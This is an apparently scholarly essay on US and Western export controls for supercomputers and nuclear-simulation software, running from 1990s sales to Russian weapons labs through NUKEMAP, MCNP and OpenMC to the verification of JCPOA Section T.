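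In early 1997 the Russian minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that he had American computers anyway. Silicon Graphics had sold several without a licence to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main weapons design centres. Press reports put them at about 4,500 MTOPS, and GAO estimated that the laboratory could link them into a system of 9,000 or perhaps 14,000 MTOPS. The company's head, Edward McCracken, said that the Russians had described the work as environmental science and that his staff had been naive. The customer had used its formal name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute of Technical Physics. The Commerce Department had included that name in a list of weapons design facilities in its 1995 handbook for exporters, and the institute's own website mentioned nuclear explosives.

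Arzamas-16, the other design centre, had obtained IBM computers. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law involving 17 computers and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The US government wanted the machines back, but after two years of negotiation Russia moved them from the laboratory to a new commercial computing centre that opened in the same town in October 1999. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003 and paid $1 million in criminal fines.

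Gary Milhollin, the campaigner for strict controls, told Congress that the government had created a "dishonor system" in which exporters profited by not looking closely at their customers. He also pointed out that the sales to Chelyabinsk-70 came to light only because Mikhailov boasted about them. The fines show that prosecutors could punish an illegal sale once they knew of it, but they are little help in estimating how many sales went unnoticed.

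In a similar case in China, a Hong Kong distributor of Sun Microsystems sold a computer without a licence to a military research institute in Changsha. The machine went back to the United States in November 1997.

Congress no longer left the decision about customers entirely to exporters. Under the defence act for fiscal year 1998, which Clinton signed that month, a company had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Officials from several departments then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the sale needed a licence. The president had to give Congress six months' notice before raising the 2,000 MTOPS level. The Commerce Department also had to check on each machine after delivery.

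The notices began in February 1998. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* covers 938 proposed sales to buyers that exporters believed to be civilian. By January 2002, about 700 computers were still awaiting inspection, and some of them were no longer fast enough to fall under the controls.

### The Cox committee's judgment on China

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, after allegations that American satellite companies had passed missile technology to China. The committee also investigated computers, and its declassified findings appeared in May 1999.

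The House Select Committee's chapter *High Performance Computers* concluded that China had been using such machines for nuclear weapons work. It gave no example of a particular American computer running a weapons calculation, and acknowledged that there was little information about how China used the machines for military purposes. It based its conclusion largely on China's needs and on the computers China had bought. China had signed the test-ban treaty after conducting far fewer tests than the United States, so it would depend more on computers to maintain its weapons.

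The committee estimated that China might have received as many as 603 American computers above 2,000 MTOPS. This figure includes 434 that companies planned to sell in the first nine months of 1998, so the true number may have been lower. About 77 per cent of the machines were below 4,000 MTOPS, and the two fastest were at about 10,000.

The committee estimated that complete three-dimensional models of a weapon would require at least a million MTOPS, a hundred times the speed of the best computer the United States had licensed for China. Two-dimensional models needed much less computing power, but were useful only for modest changes to weapons that China had already tested. The members thought the imported machines might also help China use design information that they believed it had stolen from the United States. They were unsure how useful any of these machines would be, because that depended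 on how much test data China had.

Inspections could not settle the question because they showed only where a computer was, not how it was used. China refused inspections until June 1998, when it agreed to let the United States ask to visit only some of the computers.

The Clinton administration agreed that sales to China should be for civilian purposes and that inspections were necessary, but it said that visiting every site, whatever the owner's business, would be ineffective and wasteful. Two months after the committee's findings appeared, the administration announced the first of the increases in the table.

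### Whether computing limits proliferation

All these rules were based on the assumption that a slower computer means a slower weapons programme. Critics had been attacking this assumption since before the tiers existed. In April 1990 The Washington Post (1990) published an article accusing a few officials of adding to the threat from "Third-World tyrants" by promoting supercomputer sales to Brazil, Israel and India. In June Jack Worlton, a computing specialist who had worked at Los Alamos, examined the supposed link between computer speed and weapons progress in a technical report whose title began *Some Myths About High Performance Computers*. He also objected to the word "supercomputer" because, he said, people now used it to mean almost anything.

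In 1995, Goodman and colleagues cited Worlton when they rejected what they called the common knowledge that designing a nuclear weapon takes enormous computing power. "This is not and never was true," they wrote, pointing out that the designers of the first bombs used mechanical calculators.

A country's first weapon depends much more on material than on computing. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced enriched uranium and plutonium. A state with neither material cannot make up for the lack with a faster computer. Goodman and colleagues thought that trying to prevent first weapons by controlling computers would be so futile that it might discredit export controls in general.

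They thought computers mattered for later weapons, which need more computing as well as test data. They judged that without the data, probably no computer on the market in 1995 would have been enough. The American approach to maintaining confidence in old weapons without tests required the fastest computers of all, but they thought other countries might manage with simpler safety measures and much less computing. Controls could therefore slow an existing nuclear power's weapons development and make it less sure of its arsenal, but only if they applied to computers whose export could still be controlled.

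The Cox committee's figures are consistent with this. They put the computing speed needed to simulate an advanced, ageing weapon at between 400 and 10,000 MTOPS if its owner has test data, and at more than a million if not. A good set of test results could therefore reduce the speed needed by a factor of more than 100.

GAO criticized the Stanford study as a basis for policy. It found no empirical evidence for the claim that computers up to 7,000 MTOPS would soon be uncontrollable, and no calculation of what controlling them would cost. The study's threshold for when machines become too numerous to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. The study also omitted an assessment, which the government had requested, of what countries of concern could do with the machines. Goodman told the auditors that the government did not collect the necessary data. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories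 had gathered some on nuclear weapons, but officials did not use it for the 1996 decision.

The Commerce Department replied that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. It argued that many military calculations would run well enough on machines that nobody could control, and that a fast computer did not by itself improve a country's arms industry. When GAO asked for the research behind this, the department cited only the Stanford study. The Defense Department said it had considered the risks in 1995 but produced no new documents to show this. Its own list of militarily critical technologies described fast computing as important for developing weapons of mass destruction.

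The two sides also disagreed about whether buyers could get similar computers from other countries. GAO found that American companies dominated the market and had not reported losing any Tier 3 sales to foreign rivals. Commerce answered that this was a Cold War way of looking at a global market. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said that the United States helped create the foreign supply by exporting computers and parts. That seems right, since the Cox committee reported that China had assembled several fast computers from American chips.

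GAO had the stronger argument about evidence, since the government had loosened the rules without studying who might benefit. The Stanford team was closer to the truth about the technology, since within a decade an office computer could exceed the speed they had called uncontrollable. In 1998, the team's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* described hardware controls as still viable, but much weaker than before. The team found it increasingly difficult to name an extremely important use of computers that a country of concern could achieve, but only with a machine that governments could still control.

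### Clusters of cheap machines

A speed limit on each exported computer works only if buyers can't combine slower computers to do the same work. In 1994 two NASA researchers, Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, connected 16 ordinary computers with standard office networking and ran scientific programs on them as a single machine. They called it Beowulf, and universities around the world copied it.

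The method suits many simulations because they already divide space into cells. Each computer calculates the next time step for a block of cells, then exchanges results with the computers handling neighbouring blocks. Adding computers shortens the job until they spend more time exchanging results than calculating.

Export officials saw only the individual computers. Under the 2002 rule, a civilian buyer in China could get ten servers of 100,000 MTOPS each without a licence. Linked together, they would have had a nominal speed of a million MTOPS, the level that the Cox committee had associated with three-dimensional weapon models. The real speed would have been lower, and the buyer would still have lacked the programs and test data. The committee noted that nobody had yet shown how much time and effort it would take to adapt major defence programs to linked machines, but American laboratories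 were researching this.

Buyers could also upgrade a single computer after it arrived. Johnston describes reports from 1997 that Chinese customers had bought machines of about 1,900 MTOPS, just under the threshold, and added circuit boards that took them well over it. In 1998, GAO asked government agencies about illegal upgrades, and they had no evidence of any, though with so few inspections they were unlikely to find it.

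In December 2000 GAO declared the control system ineffective because it applied to individual machines and could not stop countries from linking uncontrolled ones. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, also called for an end to MTOPS. Some people proposed controlling the network equipment that connects computers, but most of it was cheap and on sale in other countries. In January 2001, in his last days in office, Clinton said he favoured ending the controls on computer speed. The 1998 act prevented this, and an attempt to repeal its computer provisions failed in the House in May 2003 by 207 votes to 217.

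### Adjusted peak performance

The government kept a speed limit and changed the formula. The Wassenaar countries approved a measure called adjusted peak performance, or APP, in December 2005, and the United States adopted it in April 2006. APP counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers at least 64 bits long. For a computer with *n* processors, the formula is:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

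R is a processor's peak speed in teraflops, and W is a weight, 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long list of numbers and, in scientific work, usually comes closer to its theoretical speed than an ordinary chip. The result is in weighted teraflops, and the new threshold for Tier 3 was 0.75.

Suppose a server has 100 ordinary processors, each running at 3 billion cycles a second and completing four 64-bit operations per cycle. Each processor's peak speed is 12 billion operations a second, or 0.012 teraflops, so the server's peak is 1.2 teraflops. Its APP is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, which is under the threshold. If the same 1.2 teraflops came from vector processors, the APP would be 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and the exporter would need a licence.

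In practice, the new rule allowed machines made of ordinary chips to reach 2.5 teraflops. The fastest computer in January 2005, an IBM, had reached 92 teraflops. The low weight for ordinary chips was a somewhat reasonable estimate of how well they performed on real problems, but it also made the rule lenient toward the parts people used to build clusters. APP still rated one machine at a time, so a buyer could combine several that were each below the threshold. The restriction to 64-bit arithmetic mattered little in 2006, but it later made APP a poor guide to AI chips. For those, the United States uses total processing performance (TPP), which also counts arithmetic on shorter numbers.

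The Defense Science Board had suggested in 2001 that the existing controls on software were a more practical and reliable way than MTOPS limits to keep technology from Tier 3 countries. It reasoned that anyone could buy the parts for a cluster, but very few people had the programs that made one useful for weapons.

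## How the law separates weapons software from scientific software

To control weapons software, as the Defense Science Board suggested, officials first have to define it. American law divides the job among three departments. The State Department licenses exports of military items, which it names in the US Munitions List, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use items. The Energy Department guards nuclear weapons secrets and decides how far Americans may help foreign nuclear programmes. This division dates mostly from a reform of the munitions list in 2013 and 2014.

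### What the reform left on the munitions list

Category XVI of the list deals with nuclear weapons. Before the reform, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), it covered any article "specifically designed or modified" for designing or making nuclear weapons, or for devising, carrying out or evaluating nuclear explosions. It also covered models of how armed forces would use the weapons. Items connected with explosions were exempt if they were "in normal commercial use for other purposes", so a company could sell an ordinary engineering program abroad even if a nuclear test site also used it.

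The Obama administration wanted to replace broad descriptions like these with lists of specific items, so that exporters could tell which department to apply to. In January 2013 it proposed removing almost everything from Category XVI. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013) explained that the Energy Department already controlled most of these articles under the Atomic Energy Act. Radiation detectors would go to the Commerce Department. The State Department would keep only tools that model "the environments generated by nuclear detonations" (such as blast, heat and radiation) or how those environments affect equipment, structures or people. Officials asked the public whether these tools would fit better in another category or on the Commerce Department's list.

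The final rule, the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014), appeared in January and took effect that July. It kept the proposed description of the tools word for word but added an entry for parts and accessories to the category around it. Officials had left that entry out by mistake until a commenter asked about it. The rule also added an asterisk, which marks significant military equipment. A foreign buyer of such equipment must sign a certificate promising not to pass it on. The description was still unchanged in July 2026, according to *The United States Munitions List* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules.

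The new description omits the words "specifically designed" and the exception for commercial use. Exporters could previously argue that a program had a civilian purpose, but a program now seems to be covered if it models a nuclear explosion's effects, regardless of who wrote it or why. The reform therefore removed most of the category but widened what was left. The Department of State summarised and answered five comments on Category XVI, none of which objected to the wider coverage. One commenter asked whether software was covered as well as hardware, and officials confirmed that both were. Another feared that parts which keep a warhead safe, or make it detonate as planned, would become easier to counterfeit or sabotage once they left the list. Officials replied that the Energy Department had always controlled those parts and still would.

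Since the reform, the law has treated the three kinds of nuclear simulation differently. The Energy Department controls design simulation, largely because programs that contain weapon designs are Restricted Data. The State Department still controls effects simulation. Planning software was dropped from Category XVI, but much of it probably falls under Category IX, which covers military training equipment. In the 2014 rule, Category IX included software that "can be used to" model battle management, military test scenarios or the effects of weapons on the list. One commenter asked the State Department to delete this entry because elsewhere the list controlled software only in connection with hardware. The department refused because the software in this entry was itself "the object of control".

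### The European entry

Other Western countries rely on a list they agreed through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to CoCom. Entry ML21 of that *Munitions List* (2022) covers military software. It includes programs for modelling weapon systems, simulating military operations and running command networks only if they are specially designed for military use. It includes software "for determining the effects of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons" even if it is not specially designed for military use. This provision is broader than Category XVI because it includes conventional weapons, so it would cover a program that estimates what an artillery shell does to a brick wall.

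The European Union uses the same words (Council of the European Union, 2025), as does the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025). The wording is older than the American reform, since a nearly identical line appears in the *List of Defence-Related Products*, an annex to a 2009 EU directive. Leaving out a purpose test makes some sense, because a program that estimates deaths from a nuclear strike works the same way for a civil-defence office as for a general staff.

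The EU list exempts published information and basic research from ML22, which covers technology, meaning the information needed to develop, make or use a product. ML21, which covers software, has neither exemption. The drafters may have intended to exempt published programs as well, since their definition of "in the public domain" mentions software, but the list applies that definition only to ML22. The list defines basic research as seeking new knowledge of fundamental principles without a specific practical aim. A study of how shock waves travel through rock could qualify, but a study of which bomb shelters would withstand a blast probably could not.

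The British list treats source code as technology, so a British scientist who publishes the source code of an effects program may be able to rely on its exceptions for technology. The list's text contains no such exception for the compiled version, which a computer can run directly, even though compiling the source code may take only a few minutes.

### The Energy and Commerce rules

The Department of Energy's *Export Control Compliance* page describes how American agencies divide responsibility for controlling civilian nuclear exports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses equipment and materials. BIS, the Commerce Department's export agency, licenses dual-use items. NNSA decides on assistance to foreign nuclear activities under rules known as Part 810.

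Part 810 comes from a section of the Atomic Energy Act that forbids Americans to help produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad without permission. It covers help with reactors, fuel factories, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, whether the help is a blueprint, a training course or a computer program. The Energy Department has given general permission for ordinary reactor work with a list of friendly countries. For any other country, and for the most sensitive technology, such as enrichment, a company has to apply for specific permission. Until 2015 the department instead listed the countries for which companies needed specific permission, and general permission covered the rest.

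These rules deal more with the supply of bomb material than with bomb design. They matter for software because programs that simulate neutrons in a reactor can help an operator predict how much plutonium the reactor will produce. Published information and the results of fundamental research are exempt. The department defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to industrial or secret work.

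A program that computes how metal deforms, and contains no weapon design, is neither Restricted Data nor assistance with a reactor, so the Commerce Department usually regulates it. An obscure entry on that department's control list, 0D999, covers software for neutron, radiation-transport and hydrodynamic calculations, the three kinds that matter most for simulating nuclear weapons. But the entry is in the least restrictive part of the list, and on its own it requires a licence for exports to very few countries, such as North Korea.

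The main protection is the nuclear end-use control in section 744.2 of the Commerce Department's rules. An exporter needs a licence for any item under the department's authority, however ordinary, if it knows the item will be used directly or indirectly in work on nuclear explosives. That work includes research, design, testing and maintenance. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such use, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. The department can also require a licence by telling a company that a particular sale carries this risk. Exports to most close American allies are exempt from the general rule, including those to Britain and France, which have nuclear weapons. EU law has a similar control on exports for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

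### Purpose, capability, publication and knowledge

These rules rely on four kinds of test, and each has a weakness.

A purpose test classifies software by what its makers designed it to do. It spares ordinary science, and officials can check it against contracts and design documents. But a program can be useful for weapons even if its makers designed it for something else, and software written for weapons work can lead to civilian products. LS-DYNA, the standard crash-testing program, descends from a program that Livermore wrote to study a falling bomb. American rules partly allow for this, because their definition of "specially designed" generally excludes software that its developers intended from the start for both military and civilian products. This helps honest developers, but it also gives companies a reason to describe the market for their products as broadly as possible.

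A capability test is based on what the software can do. Officials don't have to guess at anyone's intentions, but they may end up controlling very simple tools. For example, the American government published the 1977 edition of Glasstone and Dolan's handbook with a circular slide rule in a pocket at the back. Readers could turn its discs to find the blast pressure at a given distance from an explosion of a given size. Category XVI covers hardware as well as software, so the slide rule fits the category's description quite well.

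It is easy to check whether software has been published, and exempting published software protects open debate, but publication has little to do with how dangerous the software is. The exemption makes sense for software that is already freely available, because controlling further copies achieves almost nothing. For new software, it creates an odd incentive to publish. American rules treat showing controlled source code to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. A professor may therefore need a licence to share an unpublished program under Commerce Department control with one foreign student, but not to post it online for everybody.

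Only a knowledge test directly addresses the government's real concern, which is who will use the program and for what. It works badly when a buyer misdescribes the work, as Silicon Graphics said Chelyabinsk-70 had done. It also works badly when someone gives a program away online, because that person may never learn who has it.

### One program, four users

Suppose an American company sells a program that computes the force that the pressure wave from an explosion puts on a building's walls and columns. The company wrote it for gas leaks and industrial accidents, and keeps the source code private. Four foreign customers want a copy.

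A building engineer in Germany uses a program to help protect the control room of a chemical plant. The program doesn't model a weapon, so it is not on the munitions list, and the company can probably sell it without a licence. If she later uses the same program, unchanged, to check whether an embassy would withstand artillery fire, it arguably determines the effects of a conventional weapon, and she may need a German licence to send her copy to a colleague in Brazil.

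A civil-defence agency in Norway might want to know which public shelters would survive a nuclear attack. If a US company adds a module with blast figures for nuclear explosions to its structural-analysis software, the program becomes a tool that models nuclear effects on structures. The company then needs a State Department licence to export it, and the agency has to sign the certificate for significant military equipment. These rules apply even if the figures come from a handbook that libraries have held for decades and the agency wants to save lives. Norway is an ally, so approval is likely, but the paperwork takes time. If the company sends an engineer to Oslo to help with the calculations, that help may count as a "defense service", which also needs approval.

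The missile contractor is in South Korea and wants to know whether its mobile launcher would survive a nearby explosion. If the company adapts the program for this job, it has modified software for the development of military equipment, and the munitions rules apply. If the contractor buys the standard version, the program remains an ordinary commercial product, but the detailed description of the launcher that the contractor's engineers enter and the results they get are likely to be controlled military information. The Commerce Department also has an end-use control for missiles, much like the one for nuclear explosives.

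The foreign weapons institute also wants the standard version. Its copy has the same status on the munitions list as the German engineer's. The two differ only under the end-use control, which depends on what the company knows. A license application that described the real work would almost certainly be refused. If the institute says it studies earthquakes, the company has to decide whether to believe it, and many weapons institutes do some real civilian research.

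If the company had instead published the program online, all four users could have downloaded it. Software that anyone may obtain and pass on is generally outside the Commerce Department's authority, so the nuclear end-use control would no longer apply. A separate rule would still forbid Americans from helping the institute with its weapons work. The version with nuclear blast figures is a harder case, because the State Department's exemption for published work mainly covers information, and the tool itself is a military article under Category XVI.

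### NUKEMAP

Alex Wellerstein, an American historian of nuclear weapons, published such a tool, NUKEMAP, online in February 2012. A visitor picks a place on a map and the size of an explosion, and the website draws circles for blast, heat and radiation. It can also estimate deaths and injuries and show where fallout would drift. Visitors have simulated hundreds of millions of explosions. The site runs in the visitor's browser, so a person who opens it abroad receives much of the program.

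NUKEMAP models the effects of nuclear explosions on structures and people, so it appears to fit the wording of Category XVI and would also fit ML21. But no public record shows the State Department trying to restrict it. Wellerstein took his formulas from Glasstone and Dolan's handbook and other public documents. A military planner would learn little from the circles it draws, which don't account for how buildings shield one another or how shock reaches a buried target. The site is therefore of almost no use to a weapons programme, though it is very useful for teaching.

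Officials have good reason to leave the calculator alone, but their restraint gives less protection than a written exception would. Another scientist who wants to publish a better calculator, with hills and streets, can't tell from the text of the law at what point the government would object. Climate research raises the same problem. Scientists who study the smoke from burning cities use general climate models, which have nothing to do with weapons until someone enters the smoke from a nuclear war and the model simulates an environment that nuclear explosions created.

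A related entry suggests that a peaceful purpose would not be a complete defence. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* for chemical and biological weapons gives examples of the modelling tools it was meant to control, including Defense Department programs that estimate the effects of an attack so that planners can reduce the harm. These programs are meant to protect people, although they are military tools and so very different from a public website.

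### MCNP and OpenMC

MCNP is a Los Alamos program that tracks individual neutrons and other particles as they pass through matter. It descends from the Monte Carlo work of the 1940s and is now one of the most widely used programs in nuclear engineering. Engineers use it to design reactor shielding, hospital physicists use it to calculate radiation doses, and oil companies use it to interpret readings from instruments in boreholes. Safety staff use it to check that stored nuclear fuel cannot start a chain reaction.

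The American government doesn't let people download the program freely. Users apply to a software centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which checks who they are and issues licences to individuals. A research group can't hand its copy to a visiting student, who has to apply separately. Applicants from some countries face further checks or refusal, and the source code is harder to get than the finished program. The ordinary release contains no secrets, but the government controls it because of its origin and because the same calculations are useful for reactors, bomb material and weapons.

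In 2011, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started writing OpenMC, a particle-transport program that does many of the same calculations as the one the Energy Department restricts. Anyone can download its source code, change it and pass it on. Argonne National Laboratory, which belongs to the Energy Department, has become one of the main contributors to OpenMC.

The law has some grounds for treating OpenMC and MCNP differently. OpenMC's developers started from published physics and worked in the open, which puts the program within the exemptions for published work and fundamental research. MCNP came out of a weapons laboratory, handles more kinds of particles and problems, and has a much longer record of comparison with experiments. A regulator may care about that record more than the physics, because users can judge from it how far to trust an answer. But the two programs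 agree closely on many standard reactor problems, so an engineer who cannot get MCNP loses much less than in 2010. Neither program simulates a nuclear explosion by itself.

Controlling MCNP still gives the government a list of users and a way to refuse the most worrying applicants. It also makes a weapons programme do more of its own checking. These benefits shrink as OpenMC improves, while the burden on ordinary researchers stays about the same. Restricting OpenMC now would not restore them, because people around the world already have the source code.

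### Researchers' complaints and the regulators' answers

Researchers mainly object that the rules treat them as exporters when they are only doing science. In 1985 President Reagan signed a directive under which the results of unclassified fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify any research it needed to keep secret. Universities have relied on this principle ever since. But research can lose its exemption from the rules if a sponsor has the right to approve publications, or if the project uses controlled information from elsewhere.

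Penalties for export offences can be severe. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, for letting two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, work with controlled data from an Air Force drone project. He received a four-year prison sentence. Because his project was military and officials had warned him, the case is of little use for predicting how the law would treat a climate scientist or the author of a website. But it did show universities that sharing data inside an American laboratory could be a crime.

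During the 2014 reform, one commenter told the Department of State that controlling new explosives merely because the government had paid for their development would hinder fundamental research at universities. The department kept the control but limited it to work funded by the Defense Department. It also exempted projects whose contracts identified both civilian and military uses, but made no such exception for nuclear effects tools.

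Officials' main answer is that a purpose test would miss items that are dangerous whatever their makers intended. Two commenters asked the department to stop controlling parts "usable in" certain missiles and to control only parts specially designed for them. The department refused because the United States had agreed to the broader wording with other governments. That wording covers any item that would work in such a missile, even if nobody configured it for that purpose. The argument is stronger for rocket motors than for blast calculators, because making a motor requires a factory, while someone may be able to write a blast calculator quickly from published information.

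Officials can also argue that broad wording does little harm if they apply it sensibly, and the fact that they have taken no known action against NUKEMAP supports this argument. But scientists have reason to want more than tolerance. In 2015 the State Department proposed stating explicitly that people need approval before posting controlled military information online for the first time. Universities and gun owners, among others, objected that this amounted to censorship in advance. The department left the proposal out of the definitions it issued the following year, but it did not say that such postings were free of control, so the question remained open, much as it had after the *Progressive* case.

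The researchers have the better argument about simple effects tools. The State Department could exempt programs that use only published formulas and data, and keep control of those checked against unpublished test results. This would protect NUKEMAP and the Norwegian shelter planners, and focus the controls on the experimental data that weapons programmes find hardest to obtain. The exemption would be harder to apply to a large program with many authors, some of whom may have worked at weapons laboratories.

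General physics programs are already exempt in practice, for users in every country. A student in Tehran can read OpenMC's source code as easily as one in Massachusetts, so governments worried about Iran have to look at what its scientists do with such programs.

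## 2003 to 2026: Iran and the ban on computer models of nuclear explosives

In 2015 Iran agreed that its scientists would not simulate nuclear explosive devices with any computer or program. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, had long been investigating whether Iranians had already done so.

### What the IAEA found

In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency listed 12 areas in which it suspected Iran of weapons work. The eighth was modelling and calculations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix C*. The agency had relied on its own inquiries and on intelligence from the United States and several other countries. Iran said the information was fabricated.

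That information described an organised weapons programme, the AMAD Plan, which Iran stopped in late 2003. Staff recorded their work, then cleaned or disposed of the equipment and workplaces to leave little evidence of it. The computer modelling, which a few people can do without workshops, seems to have continued after the programme stopped. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009.

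The IAEA called the calculations incomplete and fragmented, and it judged that the activities after 2003 were not part of a coordinated effort. In the closing pages of its assessment, reprinted in The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, the agency concluded that Iran's weapons work as a whole had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. It had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

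The inspectors' conversations with Iran show how hard it is to establish what a calculation was for. In October 2014 they asked about some Iranian scientific papers on the behaviour of neutrons. Iran replied that the papers came from the work of a man who had written a doctoral thesis, and in April 2015 it showed them the thesis, in Farsi. The inspectors noticed that the papers shared some wording and numbers with the secret studies that other governments had described to them. Iran insisted that nobody in the country had ever modelled a nuclear explosive device. It said that its modelling of high explosives was for conventional weapons and that it therefore could not discuss the work. The agency accepted that some of this modelling does apply to conventional weapons.

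The inspectors had more evidence about Parchin, a military complex. Satellite images from 2000 showed a large cylinder there, which other information linked to tests with explosives. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the inspectors' samples contained no trace of them. The inspectors did not find the cylinder either, and Iran had rebuilt much of the site after they first asked to visit. Satellite images and dust samples cannot reveal computer modelling, so the agency's finding on modelling rested mainly on documents, most of which outsiders cannot check.

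### What Section T bans

The nuclear deal of July 2015, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Iran negotiated it with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The Iran Primer's *2015 Final Nuclear Deal* gives the text of Section T, in which Iran promised to refrain from four kinds of activity that could contribute to a nuclear explosive device. The first is "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices".

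Two of the others cover certain systems for setting off explosives and certain instruments for recording explosions, such as very fast cameras. Iran could use this equipment if the Joint Commission, on which all eight parties sat, approved a non-nuclear purpose and the work was open to monitoring. Oil exploration laboratories, for example, use some of the same detonation systems. The section doesn't let the commission approve computer models or the fourth item, a type of neutron source. The negotiators presumably saw no civilian reason to simulate a bomb.

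The outright ban on models is stricter than the approval rule for fast cameras, but it gives inspectors less help in finding and proving violations. To get approval for a camera, Iran would have to disclose that it had one and what it was for. If inspectors found one that the commission had not approved, its presence would be a violation. Nobody applies for permission to run a banned model, so the ban produces no list of programs or users. An inspector who finds a suspicious calculation has to show that it models a nuclear explosive device.

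Section T is broad enough that Iran would break it by buying a model, even if nobody ever ran it. But the ban covers only models of the device itself. It does not cover a calculation of how many of Tehran's hospitals would survive a nuclear attack, or any other simulation of a weapon's effects. It also does not cover a hydrocode that simulates an artillery shell or a neutron program that simulates a reactor. American export law does almost the reverse, since the munitions list names tools for simulating effects and leaves design simulation mostly to the secrecy rules. Section T does not define "computer model", so it is unclear when a general program, given a partial description of a weapon, becomes a forbidden one.

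Iran had already promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. That treaty doesn't mention research or computing, and the IAEA's inspections under it mainly track uranium and plutonium, neither of which a simulation needs. *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2017) says that Section T closed a loophole. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, wrote the paper with Olli Heinonen, who worked at the IAEA for 27 years.

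The loophole was perhaps smaller than they suggest. In 1968 William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told the Senate that evidence that an activity was meant to acquire a nuclear explosive could show a breach of the treaty. A government could have used this argument against a country simulating a bomb, but it would have had to prove the purpose and then defend a disputed reading of the word "manufacture". Under Section T it would only have to prove that the simulation existed. The section also has no expiry date, whereas the main limits on Iran's nuclear activity were due to ease 10 to 15 years after the deal took effect in 2016.

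### The 2017 dispute over verification

Within weeks of the deal, according to Sherman's *Former IAEA Official*, Heinonen had told a congressional committee that computer models and some of the other items were "extremely difficult to verify", because they involve no nuclear material and leave no obvious sign for inspectors to find. An enrichment plant needs a large building full of machines and leaves traces of uranium that inspectors can collect, whereas a simulation uses electricity and leaves files, as all computing does. Researchers have since tried to infer a computer's task from its power use.

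The argument became urgent in 2017, because President Trump had to decide by 15 October whether to certify the deal to Congress. In August Albright and Heinonen complained that the IAEA had said almost nothing specific about Section T in its latest report. They also considered access to military sites essential, but Iranian officials were declaring those sites off limits. In September Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, told Reuters that "our tools are limited". He said that in other parts of the deal Iran had promised to declare what it had, accept safeguards or let inspectors in, but that he saw no such promise in Section T.

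The deal's defenders replied that the inspectors had enough authority. Jarrett Blanc, who had helped carry out the deal at the State Department under President Obama, pointed out in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (2017) that the IAEA had stated in August that it was verifying the section. He wrote that the agency believed it could do 90 to 95 per cent of the job under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access than the basic treaty rules.

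For the remainder, the agency could use another part of the deal, Section Q. If Iran and the inspectors could not settle a request for access within 14 days, the Joint Commission had up to seven days to consider it, and five of its eight members could decide what Iran should do. Iran then had three days to comply, so the whole process could take 24 days. The United States, the three European countries and the European Union had five votes, so together they could outvote Iran, Russia and China. If Iran refused to comply, UN sanctions could return, a step known as "snapback".

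Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work*, whose author had confronted foreign governments over Iranian nuclear activities, argued that Section T made such conversations much simpler. The listed items had no accepted use without the commission's approval, so a government would only need evidence that Iran was working with them, and could avoid a debate about Iran's intentions. The paper also argued that regular inspections would be reassuring but could not settle the matter, since critics of the deal expected Iran to cheat elsewhere anyway.

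IAEA staff reportedly wanted two further tools. The first was a declaration by Iran of its past work and equipment, to serve as a baseline. Blanc expected any such declaration to be incomplete and misleading, and thought the agency's intelligence was more reliable. The second was an agreed list of technical specifications for suspicious equipment. Blanc feared that such a list would in effect permit anything just below its limits, and the reported upgrades of exported computers in China in the 1990s give this concern some support. Russia objected to special new tools because it did not want the agency to expand its role.

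Both sides were thinking mostly of equipment, and their arguments are weaker when applied to computer models. Opening military sites would help inspectors find a test chamber, but scientists can run many calculations in a university office. Twenty-four days is plenty of time to delete files, although copies, emails and witnesses may survive. The argument about the burden of proof holds for an unapproved detonation system but works less well for models, because a hydrocode has many legitimate uses and whether a use is banned depends on what the user was simulating. The Brookings author's "accepted use" test would have helped little with the thesis that Iran showed the inspectors in 2015.

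Heinonen was therefore right that the ban would be extremely hard to verify. But neither side had a routine inspection method that would have caught a hidden model, short of searching the computers of a whole country's scientists. Giving inspectors access when there was evidence of a violation was probably the best arrangement available, and it depended on spies or informants to find that evidence. They can find it, though sometimes very late. In 2018 Israel's intelligence service stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents, some of which showed that scientists had modelled a nuclear detonation before 2003.

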